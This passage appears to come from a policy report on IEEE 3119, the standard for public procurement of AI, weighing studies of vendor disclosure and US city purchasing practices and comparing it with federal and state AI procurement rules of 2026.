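Kuehnert and colleagues cite the standard, along with the World Economic Forum's work, as an example of reforms that rely on structured documentation and disclosure. They cite IEEE's web page and do not discuss what the standard contains. StandICT.eu, a European catalogue of standards, also lists it under *Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Systems*. That entry still has the abstract from 2021, which includes a separate planning stage.

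Werner van Huffel of the Queensland Ambulance Service in Australia wrote in a testimonial for the IEEE course that two colleagues who work on data and AI had enrolled. They then briefed the service's executive committee and recommended IEEE 3119 as a "foundational standard" for its AI and procurement practices. Van Huffel does not say whether the committee agreed, and IEEE SA published the testimonial to promote the course. Three comments on the same page are credited to an "Early Adopter", but they are about the training and don't describe a purchase.

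A web search on 6 December 2026 for policies and solicitations that name IEEE 3119 found none, and no laws either. It returned only IEEE's own pages, shops, catalogue listings, forum notices and reposts. A single search is weak evidence that no agency uses the standard, because search engines cover procurement portals poorly and an agency can follow a standard without announcing it.

Showing that the standard improves purchases would require comparing similar purchases made with and without it, or at least following a few agencies through all six processes. Neither the published summaries of the sandbox effort nor the course page includes such a result. The closest evidence comes from two studies of how American governments buy AI. They don't test IEEE 3119 itself, but they test assumptions it depends on, namely that vendors will answer a buyer's questions and that purchases go through a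 formal process in which someone can ask them.

### Do vendors answer?

The GovAI Coalition formed in 2023 and has grown to more than 600 public-sector organisations, and over 50 vendors take part in its activities. Many vendors disclosed little about data and performance on the coalition's form, the FactSheet. Agencies can include the form in a solicitation or ask for it in early conversations, and the coalition keeps a registry of completed ones. Vendors generally have to complete a FactSheet before joining. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete, so each government has to judge the answers for itself.

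Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed 19 people about the form, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total. Two researchers also scored the 39 completed FactSheets independently on a three-point scale and settled disagreements by discussion. Vendors did best at explaining a product's purpose and limits, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting the top score. On training data, ten vendors got the middle score, typically because they named a type of data without saying where it came from. For example, one vendor said its permitting tool was trained on past project files but did not identify the municipalities that supplied them.

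The performance figures that vendors did give were hard to use. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Asked about performance, another cited a reduction of 70 to 90 percent in the time needed to write reports, which doesn't show whether the reports were accurate. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same test.

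The interviews help explain the gaps. Some vendors saw the FactSheet as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Vendors also feared that competitors would use public records laws to obtain whatever they told a government. Others could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data that company had used.

These reasons matter for IEEE 3119 because a buyer can deal with some more easily than others. A buyer can make disclosure a condition of the sale and offer to keep trade secrets confidential where the law allows, although the public then learns less. But a vendor can't disclose facts it doesn't have, even if the contract requires it. The buyer would need to get them from the company that made the underlying model, or test the product and accept that some questions will stay open.

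The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition and recruited people who were active in it, so their interviewees probably care more about disclosure than most vendors and officials do. If so, vendors in the wider market may disclose less. The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on FactSheets alone.

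### Do purchases go through a formal process?

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, first released in November 2024. Most worked in information technology or innovation departments, and some were procurement specialists. The researchers also read the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them.

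A purchase that went through a full solicitation followed six steps, much as the New York University primer describes. But the employees described many ways around it:

- Staff could buy anything below a certain price with a government purchasing card, and cheap AI subscriptions often fell below it.
- Free tools and donations from companies, foundations or universities cost nothing, so in some cities they never reached the procurement department.
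- A city could "piggyback" on a contract that another government had already negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.
- Vendors added AI features to software that a city already used under an existing contract.

Price thresholds use cost as a measure of risk so that officials can focus on the riskiest purchases. This works tolerably for office furniture, but even a free AI tool can do a lot of damage. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that might have passed residents' information to the vendor, which could then use it to improve its models. An IT leader there said his department had trouble even finding out about small purchases before they happened.

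Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments mostly acquire AI outside a formal process. Their interviews make it plausible that this is common, but they did not count purchases and could not have estimated a national figure from seven cities. Their sample also leans towards large cities, because they found participants through their own contacts and then through those participants' colleagues. Smaller cities may have even less oversight. If the conclusion is right, a procedure built around solicitations and negotiated contracts would miss most of the AI that governments acquire, including some that affects people's rights.

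Even when cities did negotiate a purchase, they often had little leverage. Vendors cited intellectual property to avoid answering questions in a solicitation. Some refused to give accuracy figures for separate demographic groups, to say whether they would train models on city data, or to let a city switch off new AI features. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. Another stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but cities found it much harder to leave software they relied on for daily work.

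Some cities had better experiences. A drone vendor openly described the limits of its product, and the city rewrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate. In a city whose policy required an AI review, an official asked a vendor for basic performance information and cancelled the purchase when told it was "proprietary". Reviewers elsewhere lacked the authority to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. This is probably the study's most useful finding for an agency considering IEEE 3119, because an evaluation can only protect people if the evaluator, or someone who listens to the evaluator, can stop a purchase.

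The two studies are not fully independent, because Nari Johnson, Ravit Dotan and Hoda Heidari worked on both, and both teams had ties to the GovAI Coalition. The city interviews ended almost a year before IEEE published the standard, so no participant could have used the final version.

### The danger of a free pilot

A free pilot combines several of these problems. Waters warned that an agency finds it hard to withdraw from one. She also told NASPO that a free trial may need no public deliberation, even when the product could affect very vulnerable people. Her example was the pothole detector. The podcast's host, Julia McIlroy, described "vendor creep", in which an organisation starts with a free application and later pays for it, probably without ever comparing it with a competitor's.

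Pilots are also useful as local tests. An agency can keep that benefit if it sets an end date, limits the data the vendor may collect, and decides in advance what result would make it reject the product. It should also commit to an open competition if the trial succeeds, because otherwise the vendor that offered the free product has a large advantage.

### Objections and replies

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for a large purchase, because the standard's $179 price is trivial beside the value of the contract. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) puts the median value of a state AI contract at about $1 million, based on more than 600 contracts collected by EPIC. But one city in Johnson and colleagues' study ran a generative AI pilot for only $5, and few officials would spend $179 on guidance for a purchase that small. The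 price also makes it harder for residents and journalists to check whether an agency that claims to follow the standard is doing so.

Reading and applying the 177-page standard is a bigger burden than paying for it. IEEE's four-to-five-hour course, which includes a copy of the standard, helps with the reading. An agency can reuse its rubrics and templates, so its second purchase should take less effort than the first. But the full procedure is hard to justify for a one-off purchase of a low-risk tool.

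Small agencies have the most trouble finding people to do this work. Five of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied could not develop their own AI, and employees of smaller cities were less likely to know about existing guidance or peer networks. "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI," one procurement specialist said. A standard can give her questions to ask, but another employee's department asked vendors for performance figures and could not tell whether they were good. IEEE 3119 sets no minimum accuracy, so it would not settle whether such figures are good enough.

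Waters's advice to NASPO was to start small and use the free and affordable resources now available. Agencies could also share the work. For example, one well-staffed government could evaluate a product and publish the results. Many agencies already share contracts through cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs the competition and others adopt the result. This saves a small town a lot of effort, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that it can lock many governments into the same terms. All of them would then depend on how carefully the lead state evaluated the product.

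A more serious objection is that the standard relies on vendors' answers. It does have buyers evaluate the product separately from the company, which gives them an occasion to test it, but they may not be able to do so before signing a contract. The cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had to negotiate and sign contracts before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall, and several employees regretted the terms once harms had appeared. A buyer can ask for a short trial agreement first, or for a contract that it can end if the product fails an early test. Vendors may refuse both, and a buyer with no alternative product can do little about it.

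Another limitation is that nobody has to follow the standard. An agency's leaders can partly fix this without legislation by making the review compulsory and letting reviewers reject purchases. The official who turned down the vendor with "proprietary" performance data relied on that kind of policy. An agency that adopts IEEE 3119 as optional advice would get much less from it, since the staff most eager to buy would be the most likely to skip it.

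The hardest objection to answer is that the standard covers only formal contracts, while so much AI seems to arrive through purchasing cards, free tools and donations. An agency could apply the early steps to these anyway. One large city in the study already sends anything that involves a vendor through a central review, and even a donation comes with a contract and a description of the work. Requiring this brings more purchases within the standard's scope. Three of the seven cities had set up separate AI reviews that could also cover free and cheap tools, although these worked best where staff had to use one central system for every purchase.

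### The rules and guides that buyers have in 2026

An agency that wants help with buying AI can choose among several other documents, and most of them are free.

| Document | Who has to follow it | Price | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 3119 | Nobody, unless a law, policy or contract requires it | $179 | Manage risk throughout a purchase |
| White House memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies | Free | Set general rules for federal purchases of AI |
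| General Services Administration's AI clause | Vendors whose contracts include it | Free | Protect government data and control how a system performs |
| Pentagon guidance of October 2026 | Defence buyers, who may adapt the templates | Free | Obtain truthful and politically neutral language models |
| GovAI Coalition templates | Nobody, unless a buyer puts them in a contract | Free | Help state and local governments question vendors and set terms |
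| Open Contracting Partnership's guide | Nobody | Free | Give public buyers practical advice |

M-25-22, a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, replaced M-24-18 in April 2025. Other federal rules build on it. For example, a draft AI clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, used the memorandum's definition of "American AI systems". GSA (2026) has since replaced that draft.

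The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that it is a "class deviation", which serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation. The clause applies when the government buys AI, and generally not when a contractor uses AI internally. The government may test a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. A vendor must report within seven days any material change that makes the system significantly more biased, less safe or less accurate.

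This clause is much stronger than anything IEEE 3119 can impose by itself, but it covers less of the buying process. It gives a contracting officer terms to use but doesn't help the agency decide whether it needs AI. Its notice requirement also has a gap that the pothole detector's risk register would have covered. The vendor might not have to report an update that taught the detector to recognise tents, because the update might not make it more biased or less accurate.

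Even a buyer as large as the federal government had to bargain. Will reports that the agency, which received more than 75 comments over the summer, limited a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system after a termination for cause to 25% of the affected order. It also narrowed the duties that pass to subcontractors, which now apply only if they handle government data. But it expanded the government's power to suspend a model, which the June draft had allowed only until the vendor fixed the problem. A small city using IEEE 3119 can ask for similar terms but will probably win fewer of them.

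The Pentagon's guidance has a different purpose, which is to help buyers carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI" and a later budget office memorandum, M-26-04. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that supplies templates for doing so. Buyers must comply with the White House directives but can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. One template helps the office that needs the product choose what a vendor must disclose, and the others provide wording for the solicitation and the contract. The directives concern large language models, so they would not have applied to a rule-based system like MiDAS.

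The Pentagon's lawyers and buyers have nevertheless had the same problem as the cities. An attachment to the memo acknowledges that contractors closer to the model's developer in the supply chain will have more information. Kuehnert and colleagues heard much the same from vendors who had built on other companies' models.

State and local governments, which these federal documents do not bind, are more likely to use the GovAI Coalition's templates. Besides the FactSheet, the coalition offers a Vendor Agreement, an addendum that a city can attach to a contract. It requires the vendor to have a plan for AI incidents, to remedy them, and to give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to use only the parts they considered most important. The templates are quicker to use than IEEE 3119, but the standard offers more help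 with decisions before and after the paperwork.

In an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari examined state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They classified 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, 5.3% as covering transparency and 2.4% as covering fairness and accountability. These percentages are a rough measure, since one well-written clause can be more effective than ten vague ones. Kim and Kesari recommend standard clauses aligned with NIST's framework, closer review of riskier purchases, and mandatory vendor fact sheets. Given what vendors wrote in the voluntary fact sheets, a state would also need to reject any that leave out important answers.

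None of these documents shows much sign of drawing on IEEE 3119. M-25-22 came out a month before the standard, and the GovAI Coalition had published its FactSheet and Vendor Agreement by 2024. Neither Harper nor Will mentions the standard when describing the federal documents of October 2026, although a news article could easily leave out a technical reference. Kim and Kesari's three main recommendations name NIST's framework and the practices of San José and Colorado. An agency can still combine these documents with IEEE 3119, for example by using the coalition's contract terms in the standard's negotiation process, but it will have to work out for itself how they fit together.
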